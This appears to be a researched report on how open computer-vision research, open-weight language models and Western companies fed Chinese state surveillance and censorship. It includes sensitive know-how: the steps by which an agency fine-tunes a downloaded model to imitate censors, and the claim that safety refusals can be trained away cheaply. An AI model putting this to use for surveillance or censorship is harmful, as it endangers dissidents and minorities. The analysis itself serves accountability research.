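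One of the researchers, Wanquan Liu, taught at Curtin University in Australia. According to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, Curtin concluded that he had not obtained informed consent or the required ethical approval, and he refused to answer some of its questions and resigned. He then moved to a Chinese university. According to a 2022 notice in the journal, also titled *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), the researchers did have ethics and consent approval from elsewhere, though Curtin had not known about the work. The case links a Western university to research on sorting Uyghurs by face, with public security as a stated use, but does not show that any company adopted the method.

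The best-documented product case, Huawei and Megvii's "Uyghur alert", is unlikely to have drawn on this paper. The paper appeared online on 2 August 2018, according to the journal's *Expression of Concern* (2024), and Huawei had already tested the alert by 8 January 2018. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential Huawei report, found on the company's own website, on whether Megvii's face recognition worked with Huawei's servers, cameras and cloud platform. The alert was among the basic functions that passed. Earlier academic work on ethnicity could still have helped Megvii, but IPVM's article names no published network or dataset, although it lists the equipment down to the Nvidia graphics cards.

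Huawei told IPVM that the report was "simply a test" with no real-world application, and later that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said that its products were not designed to "target or label ethnic groups", and would not discuss the document on the record. According to The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs report says*, neither company denied that the document was genuine. China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's account "purely slander". Megvii's statement is hard to reconcile with its June 2019 patent application. According to Healy, the application describes a classifier that sorts faces into Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown, and can connect to police face-recognition systems. The January report does not identify anywhere the combined system was installed, so Huawei's denial of real-world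 use remains untested.

Dahua, the second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, came closer to describing police use. A software kit on its website listed Uyghur recognition, but disappeared from the site after researchers noticed it. In a December 2019 document, Dahua wrote that Heart of City, its policing platform, gives officers "real-time Uyghur warnings". A March 2020 document mentions "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". Dahua also had nearly $1 billion in surveillance contracts in Xinjiang, including a $686 million contract to build and operate a network in Yarkant County. The use of Heart of City's warnings there is inferred from the company's documents and contracts.

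Hikvision, the largest manufacturer, advertised a camera in 2019 that could identify Uyghurs. IPVM reported in 2020 that Hikvision admitted to minority recognition and claimed to have cancelled it. The company had contracted to put face-recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques in Xinjiang's Moyu County, and it denied controlling or knowing how its technology is used in the region. It had also advertised jobs, open only to Han applicants, labelling images and video at a paramilitary police camp in Ürümqi. Healy could not determine which projects the labelling was for. When IPVM asked about the advertisements, Hikvision deleted them and said they had concerned commercial customers.

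In a 2017 draft standard, China's Ministry of Public Security called for surveillance systems that could tell Uyghurs from non-Uyghurs, and police in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu sought the same capability in tenders. The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019) summarises a New York Times investigation that found a police system had checked whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in one month. Almost two dozen police departments had sought the technology since 2018. The 500,000 checks are strong evidence that police used ethnicity recognition, and the state's role in commissioning it is just as clear, but neither finding shows which published work, if any, the suppliers had used.

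### Tracking people and joint work with state laboratories

Researchers at the vendors Megvii and SenseNets also trained their own person re-identification methods on public footage, and patents show how firms planned to combine tracking with ethnicity. Healy describes a patent from SensingTech, another Chinese vendor, for sorting a library of pedestrian pictures, with Uyghurs as one of two categories. SenseTime's patent gives the example of searching for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". Neither patent is evidence of a sale to any police force.

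Some joint work with the Chinese state is easy to confirm because papers list their authors' employers. One example is the lighting study by China's National University of Defense Technology and colleagues linked to Microsoft's Asian laboratory. Other ties are looser. The news site Coda Story reports that China's largest biometrics research conference met in Xinjiang in 2018, with a Microsoft researcher among its keynote speakers. Local police co-wrote one of the conference papers, about finding "terrorism" and "extreme religion" content in Uyghur script. The Microsoft researcher's talk gave the conference some prestige, but it is not evidence that the researcher worked on the police paper.

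Funding can connect a Western institution to police research even when none of its researchers is a co-author. An article republished by the Central Tibetan Administration, the Tibetan government in exile, describes research on predicting a person's face from DNA, some of it done in laboratories of China's Ministry of Public Security. At least two Chinese scientists working with the ministry had received money from respected European institutions. Experts thought the predicted faces might eventually be used in face-recognition systems. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the US House Select Committee on the CCP identified "multiple instances" of Pentagon-funded research that involved organisations with roles in China's mass surveillance or in human rights abuses.

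Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) presents a study by the consultancy Strategy Risks, which counted roughly 3,000 papers that two state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), had written with overseas researchers since 2020. SAIRI's director comes from CETC, the state company that built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police data system that flags people in Xinjiang for investigation. SAIRI papers acknowledge funding from the US National Science Foundation 13 times. Britain's research funder gave $13 million to a University of Bath programme that listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner and studied gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. The universities did not respond to questions from The Epoch Times, according to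 NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs*.

The number of papers and their funding acknowledgements are public record, but the foundation's descriptions of the research are less reliable. It says AlphaTracker, a system from MIT and Johns Hopkins, is capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". *AlphaTracker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for tracking laboratory mice. The tool finds each mouse with YOLOv3, marks its snout, ears and tail base, and follows it from frame to frame so that neuroscientists can study behaviour such as sniffing and chasing. The paper mentions tracking people only as a possible extension, alongside marmosets and fish, after suitable training.

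The mouse tracker is also adapted from AlphaPose, an existing library for tracking human bodies, so the original would have been more useful to a police force. The paper's listed affiliations include the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory but neither SAIRI nor Zhejiang Lab, and the similar names may explain the mix-up. One bad example does not discredit the whole study. The foundation's account of a tracking project by Carnegie Mellon and Zhejiang Lab, which it connects to "protest monitoring", may well be sounder, since following people through crowds is directly useful to police. That account needs the same check against the paper.

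### MIT's partnerships with SenseTime and iFlytek

MIT made agreements in 2018 with two Chinese companies that the US government later sanctioned over abuses in Xinjiang. The first was with SenseTime, whose founder, Xiao'ou Tang, had earned his doctorate at MIT. *MIT and SenseTime announce effort to advance artificial intelligence research*, published by MIT News, listed computer vision, medical imaging and robotics as planned areas of research. It also listed face recognition and video analysis among SenseTime's technologies, and security among the industries the company served.

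SenseTime funded MIT researchers in many fields. The projects MIT News highlighted included designing skin cancer vaccines, making decisions in agricultural markets fairer, and measuring the robustness of neural networks. Only the last has an obvious use in a camera product, and it is just as useful in other software. SenseTime also gained a prestigious partner and contact with researchers it might hire. It is reasonable to guess that the company valued these benefits more than any single result, but the published projects cannot confirm this.

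The second agreement was a five-year collaboration with the speech-recognition company iFlytek. According to MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*, Randall Davis would work on interfaces for health care, Jim Glass on unsupervised speech processing, and Joshua Tenenbaum on more human-like AI. Glass's topic is the most relevant to surveillance, because software that learns from recordings without transcripts could help police monitor calls in minority languages that have few transcripts. But a Reuters investigation, carried by the Taipei Times (2019), found no evidence that the universities working with iFlytek had directly helped create its technology or had intended their work for Xinjiang. The company declined to comment on its business with security agencies in Xinjiang.

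TechNode (2019) reported that MIT began to reconsider its relationship with SenseTime after the US put SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, Hikvision and Dahua on the Entity List in October 2019. Two years later, in response to a critical essay in the Wall Street Journal, MIT (2021) said that senior administrators review every proposed project with a Chinese organisation or funder for risks to national security, economic competitiveness, and civil and human rights, and that they had approved some, changed others and turned some down. Such a review can stop a contract or joint project, but it doesn't affect what a company's engineers learn from MIT's published papers.

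### Joseph Redmon's decision

Redmon had worried about how his detector would be used well before he stopped working on computer vision. He ended the YOLOv3 paper by asking what people would do with such detectors, and mocked the idea that the technology was in good hands at Google, Facebook and the military. He disclosed in a footnote that Google and the US Office of Naval Research were funding him. He hoped most people would use computer vision for harmless things such as counting zebras, but wrote that researchers should at least consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it.

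Joseph Redmon, the creator of YOLO, announced on Twitter in February 2020 that he had given up computer vision research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had just asked authors to discuss the social effects of their papers. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) recounts the debate. Roger Grosse, a professor at the University of Toronto, argued that predicting social effects is hard and should be left to specialists, which Redmon called "a really bad argument". Kevin Zakka, a Stanford student, thought Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness, and others suggested that he work only on medical images. Redmon had enjoyed the research, but the newsletter *Code No Evil* quotes him as saying that the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore". He did not answer the newsletter's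 interview request, and in the remarks it quotes he does not name any police or military product that used YOLO.

According to *Surveying You Only Look Once (YOLO) Multispectral Object Detection Advancements* (2024), YOLOv3 was the last version from Redmon and Farhadi. Redmon stopped contributing, but other groups continued to develop YOLO, and the published code remained in use. The mouse tracker that Chen and colleagues described in 2023 still used YOLOv3 to find the mice.

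## How are open-weight language models used for surveillance and censorship?

Companies that publish a language model's weights cannot take back the copies other people have made, just as Joseph Redmon could not take back copies of YOLO when he stopped developing it. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions, translate, summarise and write. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek all have published weights, so a police force can run them on its own computers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has caught people in China writing surveillance software that relied on Llama. It has also found a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who reported trials of DeepSeek and Qwen. Outsiders know much less about what the police went on to do with these models.

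### What language models add

Police and censors searched text by keyword long before language models existed. A filter for the word "strike" blocks a post about bowling but misses "nobody at the plant is going in on Monday". A language model is much better at catching the second post because it processes the whole sentence. An operator can write an instruction in ordinary words, such as "rate from 0 to 10 how strongly this post encourages people to stop work", and run it on every new post. To search for something else, the operator rewrites the instruction, whereas an older text classifier would have needed a new set of labelled examples.

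Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a Chinese "public opinion monitoring" industry whose tens of thousands of workers struggled to keep up with online conversation. Even a mediocre model can be good enough for censorship. Suppose a platform carries a million posts a day, of which 1,000 criticise the government, and a model catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 20,880 posts, of which only 900 are critical. A modest team can read that many, and a censor who does not mind mistakes can delete them all. Wrongly deleting a post does the censor almost no harm, whereas a false alert from a street camera takes up a police officer's time.

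Most intercepted messages contain nothing of interest. A language model can summarize a week of one person's conversations in a paragraph and flag the few passages that an analyst should read. Models can also translate, which matters most where the police monitor people whose language few officers know. Without machine translation, an agency has to hire interpreters, often from the community it is watching, and trust them.

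Much of what the police know about people is in free text, such as informants' notes and interview records. A language model can take a note like "the driver's cousin, who runs the phone shop, paid for the banner" and put the people, their relationship and the act in a table. A database can then match the cousin with phone records and travel bookings. The matching needs no language model, and Chinese systems already do a lot of it. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) examines leaked documents from Geedge Networks, which provides a commercial version of China's internet firewall. The report describes an architecture that combines each citizen's internet traffic, location and social connections in a single profile. The German broadcaster DW described a demonstration version, filled with real data, of a police tracking system for the city of Zhangjiakou. The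 security researcher who publishes as NetAskari discovered it and found his own details on its watch list.

A model can also draft a report on a person from such a profile in seconds, so an agency can keep files on people who would not have justified an analyst's time. The Chinese company GoLaxy had built profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American political and thought leaders, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). Language models sometimes produce false details, though, and a false contact in a police file could badly hurt someone who never gets to see the file.

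### How an agency adapts an open-weight model

An agency starts by downloading the model's weights. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has eight billion weights, which take up about 4 gigabytes when stored at four bits each and fit on a gaming computer's graphics card. A free program called Ollama downloads and runs the model, after which the computer needs no internet connection. Larger models need servers with several graphics cards, which a national police force can afford.

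For many tasks, the agency can stop there and simply write instructions. If it wants the model to follow its own rules more closely, it fine-tunes the model, meaning that it continues the training on its own examples. A city's internet police might have 20,000 old posts along with what staff decided about each one: ignore it, delete it, or refer it to an investigator. For each post *x*, the model gives a probability to every possible decision, and the training reduces the penalty

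−log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *y* is the decision that staff actually made. If the model gave that decision a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gave 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. After enough examples, the model imitates the censors, including their habits and mistakes.

Adjusting all eight billion weights takes expensive hardware, so engineers often freeze them and train a small addition, a technique called low-rank adaptation. For a square table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, they train two narrow tables, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *d* columns. The adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

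The agency then tests the model on posts held out of training, chooses a threshold, and connects the model to a feed of new posts. When staff overrule the model, their corrections become training data for the next version.

An agency may not need many examples to change a model's slant. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* in which researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with little or no Chinese state media in its training data, on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The model then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original did. Training a model to sort posts accurately is harder, and an agency that wanted reliable decisions would probably need more examples and consistent labels.

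### Why the developer cannot see or stop it

A company that runs a model on its own servers, as with ChatGPT, receives every request. It can look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and change how the model responds for all users at once. When an agency runs a downloaded model, the requests, answers and records stay on the agency's machines. The developer can't see that anyone is using the model or for what purpose, so even if the licence forbids surveillance, it has no way of noticing a breach. A cloud company that rents out the servers may know who its customer is, but no such company is involved when a police force uses its own computers.

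The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it after release. If Meta removed Llama from its website, existing copies would still work, and anyone who had one could share it. A safer version replaces the old one only if the user installs it.

Training an open-weight model to refuse certain requests gives little protection, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP published the results of the committees' investigation into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. They put the cost of stripping the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer on the US Entity List, at a few thousand dollars in computing. Their main concern was American dependence on China, but their point about how hard models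 are to trace also applies to police software. A user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and the results are much harder to find than a piece of equipment. Much surveillance work would never trigger a refusal anyway, because requests such as "summarise these messages" are ordinary.

### The monitoring tool that ran on Llama

The clearest case of an open-weight model in surveillance software became public in February 2025. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users were writing sales material for a product they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to their descriptions, it collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looked for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations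 about human rights in China, and sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

Another account in the group used ChatGPT to find errors in code that appeared to run the tool. For analysing posts and writing text, the code most often referred to the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, run through Ollama. This is the second grade of evidence, since somebody was building with the model. OpenAI could not see whether, how or where anyone had used the code. If the sales claims are true, the case reaches the fourth grade, deployment by a state body, but those claims come only from people who were trying to sell the tool.

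The owner of the same account also worked on code apparently meant for analysing malware, and mentioned Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model in that work. The owner asked ChatGPT for what looked like an end-of-year performance review, which claimed credit for phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) written for unnamed clients in China. The tool's developer was therefore probably a contractor with several kinds of work, which fits the pattern of vendors acting as intermediaries between researchers and the state.

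OpenAI found the Llama code only because the developer asked ChatGPT for help with it, and would not have seen the same questions if they had been put to Qwen on a local machine. Cases found this way involve people who were careless or thought ChatGPT was worth the risk, and they are probably a small share of the total. OpenAI also competes with Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and it uses its threat reports to argue for "democratic AI", so it has a motive to publicise what others do with open models. In its account of this case, however, OpenAI is cautious and says plainly what it could not confirm.

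### Trials by Chinese police

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help polishing status reports on "cyber special operations", which were campaigns to pressure and silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. One draft claimed that 300 people in the user's province were working on these campaigns, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

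The reports described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing posts and internal paperwork, mainly with open-weight models on the teams' own machines. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. YOLOv8 descends from Redmon's detector and was released years after he gave up that work.

OpenAI could not confirm the user's claim about the models, but it could check some of the other claims. The user had reported launching an unusual Japanese hashtag against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and investigators found it on several platforms from late October 2025. The user had also described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a campaign in 2023. Because these details were accurate,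 the user was probably accurate about the software too. However, officials like to appear modern when writing to their superiors, and "experimented" may mean a brief trial by a few people. The case is good evidence for the second grade and suggestive evidence for the fourth.

The user also described police arresting and interrogating a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, and operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident. The user didn't mention a model finding either victim, and the police and operators could have done all of this without one.

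This case also shows what a developer gains by keeping a model on its own servers. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and the model refused. By the end of the month, the same user was asking it to polish a report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI could ban the account and publish what it had learned, but it could not stop the campaign, which attracted almost no attention.

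Other users asked ChatGPT to help design surveillance systems. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one asked for project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan six foreign platforms for extremist speech and ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people classed as Uyghur-related were travelling. In OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), users who wrote in the vocabulary of China's public security system asked for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data.

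These requests are good evidence of what people around the Chinese security services want, but not of any role played by open research, because OpenAI identified no model underneath any of the three systems and could not confirm that anybody had built them. The travel warning system could work with ordinary database software.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues more broadly that China's new AI systems are reshaping human rights. ASPI's summary in The Strategist, *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), objects that technology companies use "AI safety" for systems that reflect human values and protect people's well-being, and leave out abuse by governments. The criticism is fair, because a model that never encourages a user to commit a crime can still be used to censor effectively.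 But even if the Chinese state uses generative AI, it may not depend on published weights, since a ministry could also get a model directly from a Chinese company.

### Leaked files and police research

NetAskari, who found the Zhangjiakou system, had earlier come across a database on a Baidu server that anyone could open. TechCrunch reported on it in March 2025. It contained 300 gigabytes of data, including 133,000 pieces of content and prompts with instructions for a model on how to classify and rank sensitive material. The newest entries dated from December 2024. According to Global Voices, the database seemed to be mainly for sorting content related to public opinion.

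The prompts are strong evidence that somebody was using or preparing a language model to find politically sensitive posts, but they do not identify who. Baidu rents server space to all kinds of organisations, so its name does not help identify the builder, and TechCrunch found no indication of who built the dataset. The files also do not link the work to Llama, Qwen or any other published model, so the leak is not evidence about open weights. It does show that the work requires little specialist knowledge, since the builder wrote instructions for a model much as any ChatGPT user would.

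In May 2026, a team from the Criminal Investigation Police University of China published a paper on a model trained to translate and assess Chinese-language content on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users through encryption and anonymous routing. Zhang (2026) explains in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* that the first difficulty was collecting the data. Sites had different login rules, tests to keep out automated visitors and defences that kept changing, so the team built a system with separate parts for logging in, making lists and downloading images.

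A small team that wants a specialised model usually starts from published weights, because training one from scratch costs far more. This team therefore likely used an open model, but that is a guess based on common practice. Its targets, dark-web markets, trade in stolen data and other illegal goods, and police in any country have good reason to watch them. The same crawler and model could read a dissidents' forum, but the published work is about trading sites and illegal material and falls well short of repressive use.

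In November 2026, Newsweek reported on another set of files that NetAskari had exposed, this time about Chinese people overseas. The files come from the Big Data Center for overseas Chinese affairs at Jinan University in Guangzhou. The centre was set up in April 2021 on the orders of the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that seeks influence over people outside the party. *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) describes how the centre compiled a list of more than 12,000 people in the chip industry from LinkedIn, Google Patents, Facebook and Twitter, picked out about 440 who were ethnically Chinese, and narrowed these to 11 "leading talents".

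The documents name an employee of a Taiwanese chip company as a target, map that person's professional contacts, and recommend tracking such people over the long term. They list the Guangdong branch of the Ministry of State Security among their readers. Feng and Tatlow presume that AI did some of the searching, but the files they describe do not identify a model. People have built lists like this by hand, and a few scripts and a surname list would do most of the narrowing from 12,000 names to 440. The stated aim of the chip files is recruitment. The tracking is covert, but the files do not describe detention or threats.

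All these cases concern China, partly because OpenAI chose China as its example of state abuse and NetAskari follows Chinese cyber operations. Downloading and fine-tuning a model is not specific to one country. Neither OpenAI nor NetAskari would have found a security service elsewhere that secured its databases and never asked ChatGPT for help.

### Languages the models handle badly

Software that reads minority languages would be very useful to Chinese police, but it seems to work less well than many people assume. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) consider how the state could enforce a law that took effect in mid-2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. It also imposes a duty to delete and report offending content, and requires local governments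 to improve their early warning of ethnic "risks". Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could provide enough labour to enforce such broad rules.

Yet when Lopez, an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, tested models for the essay, they still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. China has banned online content that incites ethnic hatred since 2017, so developers there have had years to train their models not to produce it. The essay also concludes that the state has made progress in collecting minority-language data, but that this progress is not reaching the commercial models people use.

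The test is useful, but it measures whether a model refuses to write hate speech, which is slightly different from whether it can police posts. Refusal depends mostly on safety training, which developers tend to do in the languages most of their customers speak, while recognising a forbidden post depends on the model's ability in the language. A model that can write abuse in Kazakh evidently has some ability in Kazakh, so the refusal failures may overstate how badly it would sort Kazakh posts. A better test would have the models classify several hundred real posts that native speakers had already labelled, and count the errors.

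Because the state has data that commercial models lack, public chatbots could also be a misleading guide to what the police can do. If the police hold Kazakh posts that their own officers have sorted, they can fine-tune an open-weight model on them, and tests of commercial products would not include that model.

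## How much does open research matter beside sales, state data and domestic work?

Police data can improve both face recognition and language models, and Chinese surveillance companies have had plenty of it. They also bought American hardware and software and drew on a large body of Chinese research, so published work from abroad was only one source of their ability. That work probably saved them a good deal of time on general methods, such as how to build and train a neural network. Any single paper or dataset mattered much less, because they could usually have used another. Nobody seems to have measured the time saved, so these judgements rest on indirect evidence.

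### What the patent study counted

The largest attempt to connect research with surveillance is the 2025 *Nature* study by Kalluri and colleagues, which links more than 19,000 vision papers to over 23,000 patents that cite them. The study misses some patents because it took its links from an existing database. In a manual check, over 99% of the database's links were correct, but it included only 78% of the real ones.

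Six researchers sorted the hand-read sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by the kind of human data each one extracted. Of the papers, 90% extracted such data, with 35% dealing with body parts, most often faces, 36% with whole bodies, 18% with places such as homes, offices and streets, and 1% with other traces of people's lives. Of the patents, 86% extracted human data, split 27%, 38%, 16% and 5% in the same order. Only one paper and one patent dealt purely with something non-human.

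The share that dealt with faces and bodies, 71% of papers and 65% of patents, is more informative than the 90% headline figure, because the category for places is very broad. One paper in it describes how to split a scene into objects, using a picture of an office as the example, and has little to do with watching people. The sample also paired papers published from 2010 onward with patents citing them, which excluded any paper that no patent cited. The 90% may therefore not hold for the whole conference.

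For the full collection, a patent counted as a surveillance patent if it matched any of 57 indicator words. Some of these, such as "surveillance", "pedestrian" and "prison", are good signs, but others, such as "hand", "office", "street", "purchase" and "ad", are less specific. The researchers tested each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and they dropped "store" because it often refers to computer memory. But a patent for a robot with a mechanical hand or for a way of choosing advertisements would apparently still count.

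By this test, more than 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, a little under half, were surveillance patents. A paper counted as used in surveillance if any patent citing it qualified, which inflates the totals. If every patent has an even chance of containing a listed word, a paper cited by one patent has a 50% chance of counting, a paper cited by two has a 75% chance, and a paper cited by three has an 88% chance. The share of papers that count would therefore rise as the number of patents grew, even if the research stayed the same. That could explain a good part of the rise from 50% of cited papers in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because patents that cite the same paper tend to be similar.

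The number of papers with surveillance patents rose from 332 from the 1990s to about 1,840 from the 2010s, mostly because patents cited more papers. Patents cited 664 papers from the 1990s, half of which had surveillance patents, and 2,327 from the 2010s, 79% of which did. These figures count eight years of conferences in each decade. If the share had stayed at half, the number would have grown 3.5 times instead of 5.5.

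The turn towards people seems real. Kalluri and colleagues also compared the titles of papers, which do not depend on the word list, and found that words like "shape" and "edge" had given way to words like "action" and "person". But citations are still the lowest grade of evidence. They don't show that a patent needed the research it cites, because an applicant who cites one paper on detecting pedestrians could often have cited another. The count also gives a patent for an American shopping app the same weight as one for a Chinese police system.

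### Who publishes the research

*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated how much computer vision research addresses six surveillance-related problems: face recognition, person re-identification, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. The study used software trained to identify a paper's problem from its title and abstract. It found about 14,000 papers on these problems among the 260,000 English-language vision papers published from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%.

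The 5.5% and 90% figures differ mostly because the two studies used different definitions. Acharya and colleagues left out general problems such as object detection, which are useful for surveillance but also for many other purposes, while Kalluri and colleagues counted any paper that extracts data about people. The second study could count a paper on finding cars and pedestrians in street photographs, but the first might not.

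| Country | Papers on visual surveillance, 2015–2019 | Share with foreign co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6,293 | 21% |
| United States | 1,894 | 56% |
| India | 1,681 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 751 | 64% |
| Australia | 496 | 65% |

The table counts a joint paper once for each country involved. When Acharya and colleagues instead divided the credit between countries, they found that China's share of the world total rose from 36% in 2015 to 42% in 2019. Chinese researchers devoted 6% of their vision papers to surveillance, against 4% in the United States and the European Union and 7% to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China led because it produced so much vision research of every kind, not because its researchers were unusually interested in surveillance. The count leaves out papers in Chinese, so it understates China's lead.

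Chinese researchers wrote 56% of the papers on person re-identification. If Western universities had stopped publishing on it in 2015, a Chinese vendor would still have had most of the literature, much of it from institutions nearby. Withholding general research would have mattered more. In the most cited re-identification paper of 2019, researchers at Chinese institutes suggested that the biggest driver of recent progress had been general tricks for training networks, rather than methods designed for re-identification. Those tricks, like Microsoft's ResNet design, are not specific to any application.

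Paper counts do not measure quality, and they omit secret work. Acharya and colleagues warn that even perfect publication data would not show what a country's surveillance systems can do, which also depends on its cameras, its data and the limits on its government.

### Police data and police contracts

A police contract brings a vendor money and often data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to separate the effects of the two. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms, of which 1,095 won at least one government contract between 2013 and 2019. One police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images, three times as many as Microsoft released in MS-Celeb-1M.

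The economists could not see what data each firm received, so they used cameras as a stand-in. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local government had already bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median area, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They then compared how many software products firms released before and after their first police contract. In its simplest form, the effect of the extra data is

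(*R*after − *R*before) − (*S*after − *S*before),

where *R* is the average number of products from firms with data-rich contracts and *S* the average from firms with data-scarce ones. The subtraction removes whatever any police contract brings, such as money or a good reputation. Data-rich contracts led to about two more commercial products per firm over three years, as well as more software for the government. The two groups had not diverged before they won their contracts, which makes the comparison more credible. The weak points are the camera measure and the software that sorted products by type of customer, which was right about 72% of the time.

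This is good evidence that state data help vendors, but it can't show that the data matter more than open research. Every firm in the comparison could read the same papers and download the same code, so the differences between firms don't measure how much published work helped them all. State data help explain why some firms did better than others, while published methods may help explain how thousands of firms could enter the business at all.

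Political demand drives some of the contracts. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police bought more face recognition in the quarter after local unrest. Weather that usually encourages unrest produced less of it in areas where the police had already bought a lot of face recognition, while purchases by other government agencies had no such effect. Police departments that bought more of the technology also hired fewer officers afterwards. These findings are unusual evidence that the systems work as tools of political control, although they concern areas and not identifiable victims.

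Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, an AI firm had released about ten more products, an increase of 48.6%, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues caution that these products are mostly small improvements and that repression is not the main source of China's AI innovation.

Exports spread surveillance AI to states that could not build it themselves. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, collected mainly from company announcements and news reports. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its sales of other advanced technology. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range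 of about 2 to 42 points. American exports had no such slant. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest.

On average, each of these countries had 8.5 recorded deals, only 2.2 of them with China and 0.8 with the United States. About two thirds were with suppliers from other countries. These counts may miss sales that companies kept quiet because they were embarrassing. When a government buys a finished system, open research matters only through what the vendor learned from it.

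### What American companies sold

There is much stronger evidence of harm from sales than from publications. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, reports an Associated Press investigation based on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases, confidential documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. It found that American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance firms. According to government blueprints, IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, to design the "Golden Shield", the main national policing system. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to those companies' cameras, until US sanctions stopped the work.

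The clearest example of a sale contributing to state surveillance is i2, a program for analysing police intelligence that IBM acquired in 2011. IBM licensed a Shanghai firm, Landasoft, to sell it to Chinese police. By April 2015 Landasoft was advertising a similar product of its own, and a project manager wrote in a leaked email that the platform "is developed based on i2". Landasoft's software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police data system in Xinjiang. In one week of 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them. The system flagged the pharmacist Parida Qabylqai, who had visited her parents in Kazakhstan, and guards took her to a camp. IBM told the Associated Press that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of any i2 sale to the Xinjiang police.

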